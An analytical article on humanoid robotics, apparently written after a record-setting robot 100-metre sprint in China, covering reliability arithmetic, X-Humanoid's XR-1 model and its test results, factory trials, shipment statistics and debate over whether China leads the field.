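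His argument applies at least as well to the sprint. Nobody was in the robots' way, so the race could not show whether they would avoid a person. At the finish, they ran into a padded barrier. The biomechanics expert Matt Bundle told Reuters that a good top speed is no use if the runner ends up "in a heap of broken bones". The sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang said she would be more impressed by a robot that could change direction, or notice an obstacle and decide to slow down, than by more speed.

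Making a robot safe around people is also a large project. Agility spent much of the two years before the half-marathon getting Digit to operate safely in a warehouse, according to Hurst. This is difficult partly because a two-legged robot has to keep its balance even during an emergency stop. A wheeled machine can usually cut its power and stop, but a standing humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

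So Brooks goes too far if he means that nothing from the races could be useful. Training a robot to stay upright after a push makes it safer, although safety requires more than that. In the same article, Ding praised Honor's liquid cooling and the fastest robots' light shins and feet, which reduce the energy lost at each landing. Brooks may have meant only that nobody could put the robot to work as it was, which is hard to dispute. He was also clear that a robot running safely through a crowd would change his mind, saying it "would be amazing".

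### Formula One and self-driving cars

Xinhua's commentary concedes that a factory robot does not need to win a sprint. But it argues that every gain in speed, stability and precision can still bring robots closer to being useful, and that a race gives engineers a clear target and proof that others have reached it. The claim about usefulness is plausible for stability but much less so for speed. A robot carrying a tray through a hotel does not need to run at 17 metres per second, but it does need to stay upright when someone bumps into it.

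Fern compared the sprint with Formula One. People admire the engineering and some of it eventually reaches other vehicles, he said, but nobody treats a faster lap as a revolution in transport. The comparison fits well because both involve specialised machines that run on a prepared track with a crew standing by. In both cases, other machines are likely to adopt a component or a technique, such as a better joint, rather than the whole machine.

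The comparison with Formula One fits less well in one respect, because Formula One began when ordinary cars were already common and useful, whereas few people have any use for a humanoid yet. The earliest motoring contests are a closer match. In 1894 a French newspaper held a trial from Paris to Rouen for vehicles that were safe, easy to handle and cheap to run. The fastest was a steam tractor, but the judges denied it first prize because it needed a stoker as well as a driver. The scenario events at the Games, which halved a robot's score if it needed an operator, resemble that trial more than the 100 metres does. Guo and Hurst also compared today's humanoids with the first cars. Hurst thought that expecting too much of the robots now was like complaining that an early car doesn't fly.

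Milford drew a comparison with self-driving cars, which he said could already cross a continent on highways three or four decades ago but have become safe enough for wide use only in recent years. On the best-known early trip, in 1995, Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab 5 steered itself for about 98 per cent of the way across the United States while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Engineers needed most of the next three decades to solve the remaining 2 per cent, along with city streets, pedestrians and bad weather.

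Asia Times makes the same point using medicine's distinction between efficacy, which is what a treatment achieves under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, which is what it achieves in ordinary use. A warehouse manager learns nothing from an 8.64-second sprint about how a robot will behave in its eleventh month, or when someone steps into its path.

The history of self-driving cars is a good guide to the kind of delay humanoids face, but not to its length. Public roads are an unusually hard place to start, because a car there meets strangers at high speed from the first day. A factory can keep people out of a robot's area, have it move slowly and give it one task, so humanoids could begin paid work long before they are ready for a family home. Learning methods are also far better than they were in 1995. But a car only has to drive, while humanoid makers are promising a machine that can do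 almost any physical job. Milford said only that safe and reliable everyday use could take many years.

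## X-Humanoid's plan to turn speed into reliable work

A week after the 100-metre final, Guo Yijie told Baptista that X-Humanoid now wanted "to turn high performance into high reliability and high usability". Guo said the immediate challenge was to make the robot and its movement control stable and reliable enough for everyday use. The AI that would let a robot do complex tasks by itself would take longer, he said.

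This order makes commercial sense because a factory can use a robot that repeats one simple job all day, but not a clever one that keeps falling over. But factories already have dependable machines for repetitive jobs, such as robot arms bolted to the floor. In October Beijing News surveyed the humanoids at work in Chinese factories and found them mostly in jobs where parts arrive in varying positions or products change often. A humanoid without much AI would have to compete with conventional machines at what those machines already do well. The second half of Guo's plan therefore matters even for fairly simple work.

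### One good run or a hundred good steps

A robot needs only one good run to set a record, but it has to succeed on every run to complete a job. A robot that falls in half its runs has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one clean run in ten. If a job consisted of ten such runs in a row, the robot would finish it 0.1 per cent of the time.

If p is again the chance of success at each step, the calculation used for the firefighting contest becomes, for a job of n steps,

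P = pⁿ

A robot that completes each step 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step job. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs, it must complete each step about 99.99 per cent of the time (0.99^(1/100)). Engineers who have reached 99 per cent per step must still remove 99 of every 100 remaining failures.

The formula slightly understates a robot's chance of success, because a robot can often try again, as the firefighting robots at the Games did. In a January press release, X-Humanoid (2026) described a parts-sorting demonstration by Tiangong 2.0, an earlier general-purpose humanoid, in which the left arm picked up any part that the right arm missed. But the same AI model controls both arms, so both would probably miss a part that the model fails to recognise.

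High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a trial in which the G2, a robot from PIABOT Robotics, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the company. By a standard statistical rule, n tasks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, here 0.13 per cent. At that rate, a job of 100 such tasks would go wrong about one time in eight. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the robot would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without an error, which would take about 13 shifts like this one.

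Reliability depends on breakdowns as well as mistakes. If a robot works for T hours between breakdowns and each repair takes R hours, it is available for a fraction T/(T + R) of the time. A robot that breaks down once every eight hours of work and takes two hours to repair is available 80 per cent of the time. The sprint teams had backup machines and repair crews waiting, but a factory would have to pay for both.

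### What Tang Jian can and cannot put a date on

Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told Cheng in their interview that load, stability, reliability and efficiency are "linear" limits, which engineers are steadily pushing back. He called generalisation, the ability to succeed at tasks and in places not encountered in training, a "non-linear" limit. Tang said nobody yet knows when engineers will overcome it, but once they do, robots will spread very quickly.

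Engineers can measure how much load a stronger joint lifts and plan the next improvement. But a robot that has learned to fold ten kinds of shirt may fail on the eleventh, and no known amount of further practice guarantees success.

Reliability is harder to classify. As a robot gets closer to 99.99 per cent reliability per step, more of its remaining failures are likely to come from odd cases, such as a dented box or sunlight on a label. Beijing News cites researchers at Donghua University who found that changing light, non-standard parts and worn equipment can all degrade a system that performed well in the laboratory. These seem to be partly failures of generalisation. If so, Guo's first goal depends to some extent on solving generalisation, and Tang cannot say when that will happen.

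Tang plans to introduce robots in stages. The first stage covers structured and semi-structured sites, mainly in industry, where he expects large-scale use in 2026 and 2027. Commercial services, such as guiding shoppers and making coffee, come next, but he gave no date for them. Homes come last, in at least three years (2029 at the earliest) and perhaps more than five. X-Humanoid is already developing technology for all three stages.

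The order is more convincing than the dates, because household robots depend most on generalisation. Tang also said that algorithms for generalisation would definitely see a major breakthrough within three years. This can be consistent with his statement that nobody knows when the problem will be solved, because a breakthrough could fall short of a solution. He added that such a breakthrough would not by itself bring what people call robotics' "ChatGPT moment", which he defines as a robot entering an unfamiliar place and carrying out any task it receives with a high success rate.

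### Planning, predicting and acting

X-Humanoid's software has two layers. XR-1 outputs target joint positions and gripper commands, and the lower layer, a controller specific to each robot body, carries them out. In principle, an improvement to XR-1 can therefore benefit every body that uses it.

XR-1 is not enough for long jobs. Tang said that vision-language-action models can do simple operations but lack the "imagination" for complex ones. World-action models, which predict what will happen next, have that imagination but are poor at planning long tasks. Vision-language models, which interpret images and text, are better at planning and reasoning. X-Humanoid has combined all three types of model.

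This could help a robot unload a trolley, for example. The planning model might select which box to move first. The world model might predict that pulling out the bottom box would topple the stack, and the action model would then move the arms to the top one. Tang gave no success rate for the combined system.

X-Humanoid's planning model is Pelican-VL, and its world model is WoW. Beijing's internet regulator approved both in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026). The approval was a legal step for generative AI and is not evidence of how well the models work in a robot.

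The action model is better documented. *XR-1* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a shortage of training data. Recordings of robots, which include the joint movements, are expensive to make, and the plentiful videos of people contain no joint movements for a robot to copy.

XR-1 connects the two kinds of data through a shared set of codes. One network compares two video frames a short time apart and compresses the change between them into a code. A second network does the same for the robot's joint movements over that interval. The system then replaces each code with the nearest entry in a common codebook. Training reduces an error, called the loss, which differs for robots and people:

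Robot recordings: loss = L(vision) + L(motion) + L(alignment)

Human videos: loss = L(vision)

The vision term measures how badly the network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The motion term measures the same kind of error for the joint movements. The alignment term penalises visual codes that differ from the motion codes for the same moment, which discourages the network from encoding irrelevant changes such as camera shake. A video of a hand lifting a cup can then share codes with a recording of a robot arm lifting one, even though nobody measured the hand's joints.

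In the second stage, XR-1 learns to predict these codes and the robot's actions from images and instructions. In the third, engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks, which people record by operating the robot remotely.

### How often XR-1 succeeds

Fan and colleagues tested XR-1 on six robot bodies, one fewer than Tang now counts. The most relevant results are from Tiangong 2.0, which they had left out of the first two training stages. XR-1 averaged 72 per cent over 20 tasks, far ahead of the best rival model, π0.5, at 41 per cent. Some of the tasks were much harder than others:

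| Task on Tiangong 2.0 | XR-1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 90% | 80% |
| Pour gear oil | 85% | 75% |
| Hang a cup on a holder | 75% | 35% |
| Insert a toy block | 55% | 20% |
| Gather tools | 25% | 20% |
| Assemble a valve | 15% | 0% |
| Collect screws | 15% | 0% |

This is a large advance over other models but still far below what a factory needs. Three tasks in a row at 72 per cent each would all succeed only 37 per cent of the time, the same as 100 steps at 99 per cent each. The robot also tried each task only 20 times, which is too few to demonstrate industrial reliability. Even 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the true rate was probably above 86 per cent.

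The hardware may partly explain the low scores for screws and valves. The robots in these tests had simple parallel grippers, and a hand with several fingers might have done better. Fan and colleagues describe high-precision manipulation as a remaining difficulty.

They also tested generalisation directly, using a pair of fixed robot arms. XR-1 swept up unfamiliar rubbish in 65 per cent of attempts. It hung a cup in only 30 per cent of attempts when the lighting changed, and did no better when there were extra objects on the table. Factories can control lighting and clear worktops much more easily than families can, so these results support Tang's decision to put factories first.

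XR-1 succeeded more often with more training data. On six tasks with another pair of arms, its average success rate was 29 per cent with 1 per cent of the first-stage data and 65 per cent with all of it. Second-stage training on X-Humanoid's wider collection of robot data raised the average to 82 per cent. In a smaller test, adding human videos raised the average from 32.5 to 38.3 per cent, but the difference was seven attempts out of 120 and could well be chance.

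Tang thinks a qualitative change will take between one million and ten million hours of data. XR-1's four datasets contain about 164 million frames. At 10 frames a second, that is roughly 4,600 hours, less than 0.5 per cent of his lower figure.

Tang considers variety even more important than quantity, and complains that data-collection centres produce recordings that are too similar. X-Humanoid's own centre had more than 30 small sets when Beijing News visited in June. They included kitchens, bedrooms and shops, and staff could rearrange them to add variety. Some workers steered robots through tasks, while others wore head cameras and did the tasks themselves. Tang also wants robots to train at real workplaces, like apprentices.

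The centre's quality rules may create another gap, because a recording passes only if the main task is completed properly, for example without a collision. That is sensible for teaching the correct movement, but a robot also needs examples of dropping a part and picking it up again. If X-Humanoid discards all the failed recordings, its models will be trained on few of the situations that matter most for reliability.

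### Boxes at an engine factory

The clearest example of X-Humanoid's robots doing useful work is at Foton Cummins, an engine factory in Beijing, where the wheeled Tianyi 2.0 has lifted boxes weighing 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves. The job suits the first of Tang's stages because the boxes keep their shape and the floor is flat.

X-Humanoid and the factory differ on how far the project has got. In January, X-Humanoid said in a press release that Tianyi 2.0 and Tiangong 2.0 were "now operating" on an unmanned production line at the factory, and called this a move from controlled testing to live industrial production. In September, Baptista reported that the factory called the work an early-stage exploration. The factory's description deserves more weight because it is more recent and the factory isn't selling the robots. Both could be accurate if the robots moved real boxes on a real line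 as part of a trial. Neither account gives the number of boxes moved per hour or how often a person had to step in.

X-Humanoid has not disclosed its sales or commercial deployments. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that 1,000 robots had come off X-Humanoid's pilot line by the end of January. In June, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the line had delivered more than 1,000. Neither report names the recipients, many of which may be universities and research institutes.

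The company's main hope for larger sales is Tiangong 3.0, a full-size humanoid that it launched in February. 北京日报's *“天工3.0”下半年开启规模化量产* (2026) describes it as a better worker than Tiangong Ultra. X-Humanoid planned to begin volume deliveries in the second half of 2026, for production lines, warehouses, services and maintenance in special environments, according to Gasgoo's *TianGong 3.0 to enter mass delivery in H2 2026* (2026).

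X-Humanoid and D-Robotics, which developed the robot's chip, compressed the AI model to less than a fifth of its original size so that it could run on that chip. Such compression can reduce accuracy. Fan and colleagues' light version of XR-1, a different model from the one in Tiangong 3.0, averaged 57.5 per cent on six tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent for the full version with similar training.

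Reports since September add little about X-Humanoid. The October survey by Beijing News describes factory robots from several other makers, including one that loads a battery cell about every two seconds at a SAIC-GM plant, but none from X-Humanoid. In November, People's Daily Online introduced a film about Beijing-made humanoids that scan and carry boxes in factories, but did not name their makers. The Foton Cummins trial therefore remains the best public evidence.

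X-Humanoid has also started offering commercial services. In December 2025 it released a tour-guide system in which a robot leads visitors round an exhibition and controls the lights and screens without staff, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases China's First Fully Autonomous and Unmanned Humanoid Robot Tour Guide* (2025). Guiding visitors requires speech and navigation but little handling of objects, so it is probably easier than making coffee.

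Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) reported that seven robots from another company, Ai² Robotics, served drinks for seven days in a row at the media centre of the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. A week of service is better evidence of reliability than a single demonstration, but the report omits how many drinks the robots served and how much staff helped them.

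### Half as productive as a person

UBTech, a large shareholder in X-Humanoid, makes its own factory robot, the Walker S2. In January, UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) carried the remarks, which Tam made to the Financial Times. UBTech would benefit from a higher figure, so the robot is unlikely to have been much more productive than he said.

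Tam added that manufacturers were still racing to order the robots for fear of falling behind competitors. An order is therefore weak evidence that a robot already pays for itself. According to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that researches China, the company wants its robots to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027.

A slow robot can still be useful if it works long hours. The Walker S2 changes its own battery and can operate almost continuously. At 40 per cent of a person's pace, it would need 20 hours to do the work of an eight-hour shift, and at 30 per cent it would need more than a day. But running the robot overnight saves little if someone has to stay and watch it, so a slow robot's value depends heavily on its reliability.

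Tang was more optimistic in August, when he told Cheng that robots at the Games had gradually come closer to human efficiency in handling tasks. The technology may have improved since January, but the firefighting robots at the Games still worked more slowly than people.

Robots can already be faster than people at some narrow jobs. Xinhua's July report describes a G2 tapping holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. If it sustained that time, it would produce about 40 per cent more parts per hour. Another company, Aitu, reported that its robots separated fabric pieces successfully 97 per cent of the time for one type of product and fabric, or about one failure in every 33 pieces. At 20 seconds a piece, a person would have to help about every 11 minutes unless the robot could recover by itself.

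### What carries over from the sprint

X-Humanoid wanted its robots to be "higher and faster" on the track and "better at working" in the scenario events, Tao reported. The joints are probably the most direct link between these two goals. Beijing News reported in June that X-Humanoid makes several core types of joint, which it can use in different parts of its robots, and was working on their cooling and torque.

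A box-lifting robot needs much less power than a sprinter. Raising a 12-kilogram box by 1.5 metres takes about 180 joules, so Tiangong Ultra's kinetic energy at top speed would be enough to lift 60 such boxes. Holding the box half a metre in front of the shoulders requires about 59 newton-metres of torque from the two shoulder joints together, and their motors produce heat the whole time even though the box is not moving. Better cooling is therefore more useful to a warehouse robot than extra peak power.

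Racing can also reveal weak parts, but a sprint is a poor test of wear. The winning times from the opening heat, the semi-final and the final add up to 27 seconds, while a work shift lasts eight hours. The half-marathon was a better test of durability because it involved thousands of landings.

Before the final, Guo worried about differences between copies of the robot, and a customer who buys 50 robots will expect them all to behave alike. X-Humanoid's pilot line gives each of the more than 1,000 parts in a robot its own identity code, which should help engineers trace why one copy behaves differently from another.

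Balance carries over to robots with legs. X-Humanoid's best example is Tiangong Omni's climb to the 17th floor, which is 16 storeys, or about 380 steps at 24 a storey. If one bad step would end either attempt, a robot that takes each step with 99 per cent reliability would finish the climb 2 per cent of the time and a 50-step sprint 61 per cent of the time. The climb is much better evidence of reliability than the 100 metres, provided Omni did not need many attempts. Guo expects smaller humanoids like Omni to find early work in commercial services and light industry, and thinks Tiangong Ultra could eventually do outdoor inspection or emergency rescue. Balance matters far less at Foton Cummins, where Tianyi 2.0 moves on wheels.

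The map-based method that kept Tiangong Ultra in its lane could also guide a wheeled robot to a shelf, although people and trolleys in a factory move after engineers have made the map. The method located the sprinter to within centimetres, but Fan and colleagues note that errors of that size can ruin delicate handling tasks. Once a robot reaches the shelf, its cameras therefore have to guide its hands.

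The running policy has the fewest uses, since few jobs require a humanoid to run. One exception is X-Humanoid's work with the sports brand Li-Ning, whose laboratory uses humanoids for long, intensive tests of running shoes.

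## What the record shows about China's position in humanoid robotics

Baptista presented the 8.64-second run as a sign of "China's growing lead in humanoid robotics". A 100-metre race is direct evidence only about how fast the robots' bodies are. A lead could also mean that Chinese companies build bodies more cheaply, ship the most robots, have the AI that copes best with unfamiliar tasks, or make robots that earn more than they cost.

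### A race between Chinese robots

Teams from 16 countries came to the Games, but Majumdar noted that the companies there were mostly Chinese. All three makers with reported times in the large-group sprint, X-Humanoid, Honor and Unitree, were Chinese. The result therefore compares Chinese makers with one another. It cannot show how fast a robot from Tesla, Figure or Agility, three of the best-known American makers, would have run, or whether those companies could have built a sprinter.

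American and European companies have been working on projects that would not benefit from a top speed of 17 metres per second. Campbell (2026) reports in *The Robots Cometh* that Tesla eventually wants to build 10 million of its Optimus humanoids a year. Figure sent its newest model to a BMW plant in South Carolina in June, after an earlier one had helped to assemble 30,000 cars there in 2025. Agility has placed robots with Toyota and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre. In Europe, according to The Next Web, NEURA Robotics is building "gyms" where robots can train in messy surroundings, and the London company Humanoid has raised $152 million and has arranged for Bosch to manufacture its robots.

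The race is still good evidence that China is strong in robot bodies. Two Chinese companies, one of them a phone maker, separately built humanoids that beat Usain Bolt's time, and their times were close in every round, so the result was not the work of one exceptional team. Campbell quotes Elon Musk, whose company Tesla competes with the Chinese makers, telling an audience that he saw no "significant competitors outside of China".

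Chinese humanoids also tend to be cheaper. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that they cost at least 20 per cent less than foreign ones on average, partly because they contain more local parts. Some small models cost under $6,000, while EngineAI of Shenzhen charges about $26,600 for a basic humanoid and Matrix Robotics of Shanghai charges about $99,000 for one with dexterous hands.

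The average price of a humanoid robot worldwide fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to data from research firm IDC in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The average can fall even when every robot's price stays the same if small robots make up more of the sales, and small robots have sold very well in 2026.

### Counting the shipments

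Research firms agree that Chinese makers ship nearly all the world's humanoids, but their shipment totals for the first half of 2026 differ. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total at over 22,000, and IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) gives IDC's figure as nearly 25,000.

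Chinese industry bodies have published much higher numbers. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted over 30,000 robots from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

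| Counted by | Shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | – |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | – | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (China only) | – | – | 97% |

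None of these reports explains the gap. Differing definitions could account for much of it, since counts may differ on whether to include wheeled robots with humanoid upper bodies and small entertainment robots. Even AgiBot, the largest maker, has used two figures for its own shipments. In September it told the business outlet Yicai it had shipped over 8,600, which matches IDC's count, according to Hu Shujuan (2026), in *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*. In October it cited Counterpoint's figure of 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

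Reports on IDC's data also give a figure of 77.9 per cent for China, which is the share of robots that went to customers there, whoever made them. The 95 per cent in the table is the share made by Chinese companies. About 5,500 of IDC's 25,000 robots went to customers outside China, but makers from other countries shipped only about 1,250. Chinese makers must therefore have supplied at least three-quarters of the market outside China.

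The best comparison with individual American companies is from 2025. According to CGTN (2026), the consultancy Omdia credited AgiBot with shipping over 5,100 robots, Unitree with 4,200 and UBTech with 1,000. Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500, but so did Leju, EngineAI and Fourier, which are among China's larger makers. The difference in volume between the two countries came mostly from AgiBot and Unitree.

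*China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley for the claim that the top Chinese firm shipped about 36 times as many robots as "its US counterparts". This must compare the firm with one American company at a time, since its 5,100 robots divided by 36 is about 140. On Omdia's figures, AgiBot shipped between three and eleven times as many robots as the three American makers combined.

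Tesla's robot count may be higher than Omdia's range suggests. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5 per cent of the world's humanoid installations in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Counterpoint's growth forecast for 2026 implies a 2025 total of about 16,000, so Tesla's share would be close to 800 robots. The figures may differ because Tesla can install robots in its own factories without shipping them to a customer.

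The newest figures leave the ranking of countries unchanged. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide from July to September, according to the Russian business agency ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). AgiBot had 28.8 per cent, Unitree 26.1, UBTech 19.8, Booster Robotics 5.3 and Galbot 5, and all five are Chinese. If these shares are for the quarter alone, UBTech shipped about 3,200 robots in three months, over three times as many as in the first half of the year. The total for the first nine months was over 38,000, which is fewer than the Committee of 100 had counted in China in six months.

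### Why hardware improves quickly in China

Baptista attributes the pace to state-backed research, deep supply chains and intense competition. He does not explain how these factors increase it, but all three can help engineers try more versions of a design in the same time.

Suppliers have the most direct effect. Over half of the world's hundred key suppliers of parts such as servo motors, 3D-vision sensors and reducers (the gearing in a joint) are Chinese, according to Stanciuc. If each new version of a joint were 5 per cent more powerful than the last, a team that got new parts every four weeks could build 13 versions in a year and gain 89 per cent in power (1.05¹³). A team that waited ten weeks for imported parts could build five and gain 28 per cent. Real improvements are less regular and get smaller as a design matures, but the gains from getting parts sooner still compound.

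The racing robots developed at about this pace. Honor gave Lightning longer legs within four months of the half-marathon, and Unitree built "Superman" in just over three months. However, X-Humanoid designs its own joints, and Unitree has developed its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). For leading companies like these, local suppliers probably matter more for machining, materials and smaller components.

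The state pays for some of the research and buys robots. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more funding and risk-sharing in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Hu cites IDC analysts who say that local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies set up innovation platforms, publish jobs they want robots to try, and place orders. X-Humanoid, which has both state and private investors, is one such platform. When it releases a model like XR-1 openly, smaller companies can build on it without paying to repeat the research.

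Chan reports Morgan Stanley's finding that many of the orders for humanoids in 2025, worth over 2 billion yuan ($295 million), came from state-owned enterprises that wanted the robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. Such orders can help a company even if the robots do little useful work, because parts suppliers need to expect a certain volume before they will pay for a production line.

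Some American politicians regard this support as unfair. In June three members of Congress introduced the Guard Act, a bill to ban Chinese robots that the government considers a threat to national security. One of them, John Moolenaar, accused Unitree of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" and threatening to bankrupt its American competitors, according to Campbell. Unitree does not appear to be selling below cost. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reported that the market researcher TrendForce put the company's gross margin at 60 per cent, which means that it spent about 40 yuan making its products for every 100 yuan of sales. That margin could still reflect subsidies if public money lets universities and state companies pay more than they otherwise would.

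Competition also pushes the makers to improve. Honor's and X-Humanoid's sprinters both got faster in every round. But many of China's humanoid makers are presumably solving the same problems separately and selling too few robots to recover the cost. The country had over 140 makers and 330 models in 2025, and Xinhua puts its shipments that year at 14,400. AgiBot and Unitree accounted for around 10,000 of them, which leaves an average of about 30 robots for each of the others. The Chinese government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble.

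### Who buys the robots

Research, data production, entertainment and performance still accounted for over 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint. Service and guidance made up about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 and warehousing and logistics 5. IDC, which groups the uses slightly differently, put research, education, display and government data-collection centres at 69 per cent, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. Its analysts say demand in education is spreading from universities to vocational colleges and schools.

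Manufacturing and logistics account for 18 per cent of Counterpoint's total, or about 4,000 robots. Even if all 1,250 foreign robots in IDC's count had gone to factories and warehouses, Chinese makers would have sent about twice as many there. So China probably leads in humanoids placed in industry, although most of its output goes to other uses.

Robots in factories may still be on trial. According to MERICS, Airbus has agreed to buy UBTech's Walker S2 but calls the project an "early concept testing phase", and UBTech rates the robot at no more than half as productive as a worker. The Committee of 100, however, argues in its report that the industry has moved past small trials into routine deployment at scale, and cites the 40,000 shipments as evidence. But shipment figures count robots that leave their makers, regardless of how they are used afterwards. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot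 shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, gives the same total and describes leading makers putting robots to work on "trial factory lines".

Some deployments look more settled. Galbot told Xinhua that its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies in more than ten Chinese cities. Robots from the American company Figure helped build 30,000 cars at BMW, which suggests sustained use, although Campbell does not say how many robots took part or how much of the assembly they did. Neither example shows that a humanoid pays for itself, since that would require knowing what the robots cost, how much work they complete and how many hours staff spend helping them.

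### American chips and Chinese data

The evidence for a Chinese lead is weakest in AI. Chan writes that by some measures the United States has the advantage in the "brains" of humanoids, while China leads in mass production, hardware and the collection of training data. Chinese robots also use some American computing hardware. Nvidia announced in June that its Jetson Thor chip would go into Unitree H2 humanoids sold to research institutions.

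Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Beijing robot maker Robotera, disagrees and told Xinhua that China leads in the algorithms too. X-Humanoid's tests give this some support. On its Tiangong 2.0 robot, XR-1 succeeded far more often than π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. However, X-Humanoid chose the tasks and ran them on its own robot. A fair ranking would need an outside laboratory to test both countries' models on the same unfamiliar tasks.

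China's production volume could eventually help it improve robot software, because even robots that do no paid work can record training data in data-collection centres for later models. But Eric Guo, who heads AI² Robotics in Shenzhen, told Chan that robots need data from a wide variety of public and private places to learn more than single tasks, and that collecting enough could take years.

### Unitree's listing and its founder's forecast

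Three days before the opening heat, Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on a stock exchange in mainland China. It sold $900 million of shares at a company valuation of $9 billion. The shares closed 460 per cent higher on 19 August, their first day of trading in Shanghai, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from their ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

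The rise overstates how far investors had changed their minds, because Chinese regulators tend to keep the initial price low and large first-day gains are common. The shares fell 19 per cent the next day and another 2 per cent the day after. The often-quoted valuation of $66 billion is based on the opening price, which was 629 per cent above the initial price. The first-day gain of 460 per cent made the company worth about $50 billion, and the two falls reduced that to about $40 billion. That is close to the $39 billion at which private investors valued Figure in 2025, although Figure ships far fewer robots.

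At $40 billion, Unitree was worth about 160 times its 2025 revenue of roughly $250 million. But it is profitable, earning 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. SAG estimates that its humanoid shipments rose 170 per cent in the first half, while its total revenue rose only 49 per cent. Cheaper humanoids or slower sales of its robot dogs could explain the difference. Unitree has committed to expanding its capacity to 75,000 humanoids a year, more than the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects to be shipped worldwide in 2026.

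The day after the listing, Unitree's founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the field's "ChatGPT moment" could take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. By that he means a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and carry out about 80 per cent of the tasks people give it in speech or text. In 2025 he had expected it within five years at most. Wang said Unitree's robots were still less efficient than human workers, needed retraining for each new task, and could go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement.

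His forecast deserves attention because he had strong commercial reasons to give a shorter one. The share price could still be consistent with it, since investors may be willing to wait ten years for a very large market. But they would be paying for robots that Unitree does not yet know how to build. Its current profits come largely from laboratories, schools and performances, where customers can accept a robot that needs frequent help.

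### Chinese and foreign readings

Chinese state media treat the Games as one sign of a wider national success. The boldest statement came before the Games, when Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) cited shipments and Unitree's share offering to announce a "full-fledged global lead in humanoid robotics". It also placed robotics beside AI and innovative medicine in a "new new three" of strategic industries. Two weeks later Xinhua linked Unitree's listing, the Games and new deployments in one account of the industry's momentum. Wang Ying (2026), in *One giant leap for humanoid kind*, opens with the broken sprint records and asks whether the "iPhone moment" has arrived, but later quotes Wang Xingxing's caution.

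Officials made narrower claims about the sport itself. Jiang Guangzhi of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau told Xinhua that every extra centimetre or kilogram reflected better joint motors and reducers. This is the easiest official claim to defend, because it concerns hardware, which the events test. X-Humanoid's chief executive, Xiong Youjun, went further, saying the industry was on the "eve of the ChatGPT moment". The company's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, was more cautious about when robots would learn to generalise.

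Outside analysts mostly accept that China leads in production but question the demand. GDN Online (2026) reports that SAG's data show an "early lead against US rivals". Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the American think tank New America, told Chan that humanoids remain expensive to produce, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings. MERICS considers China's robots cheaper than others but still "far too expensive for widespread deployment". Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners thinks the robots have too few uses for companies to really begin mass production. American and Japanese start-ups are also struggling to find industrial buyers, so weak demand does not by itself give China's rivals a chance to catch up.

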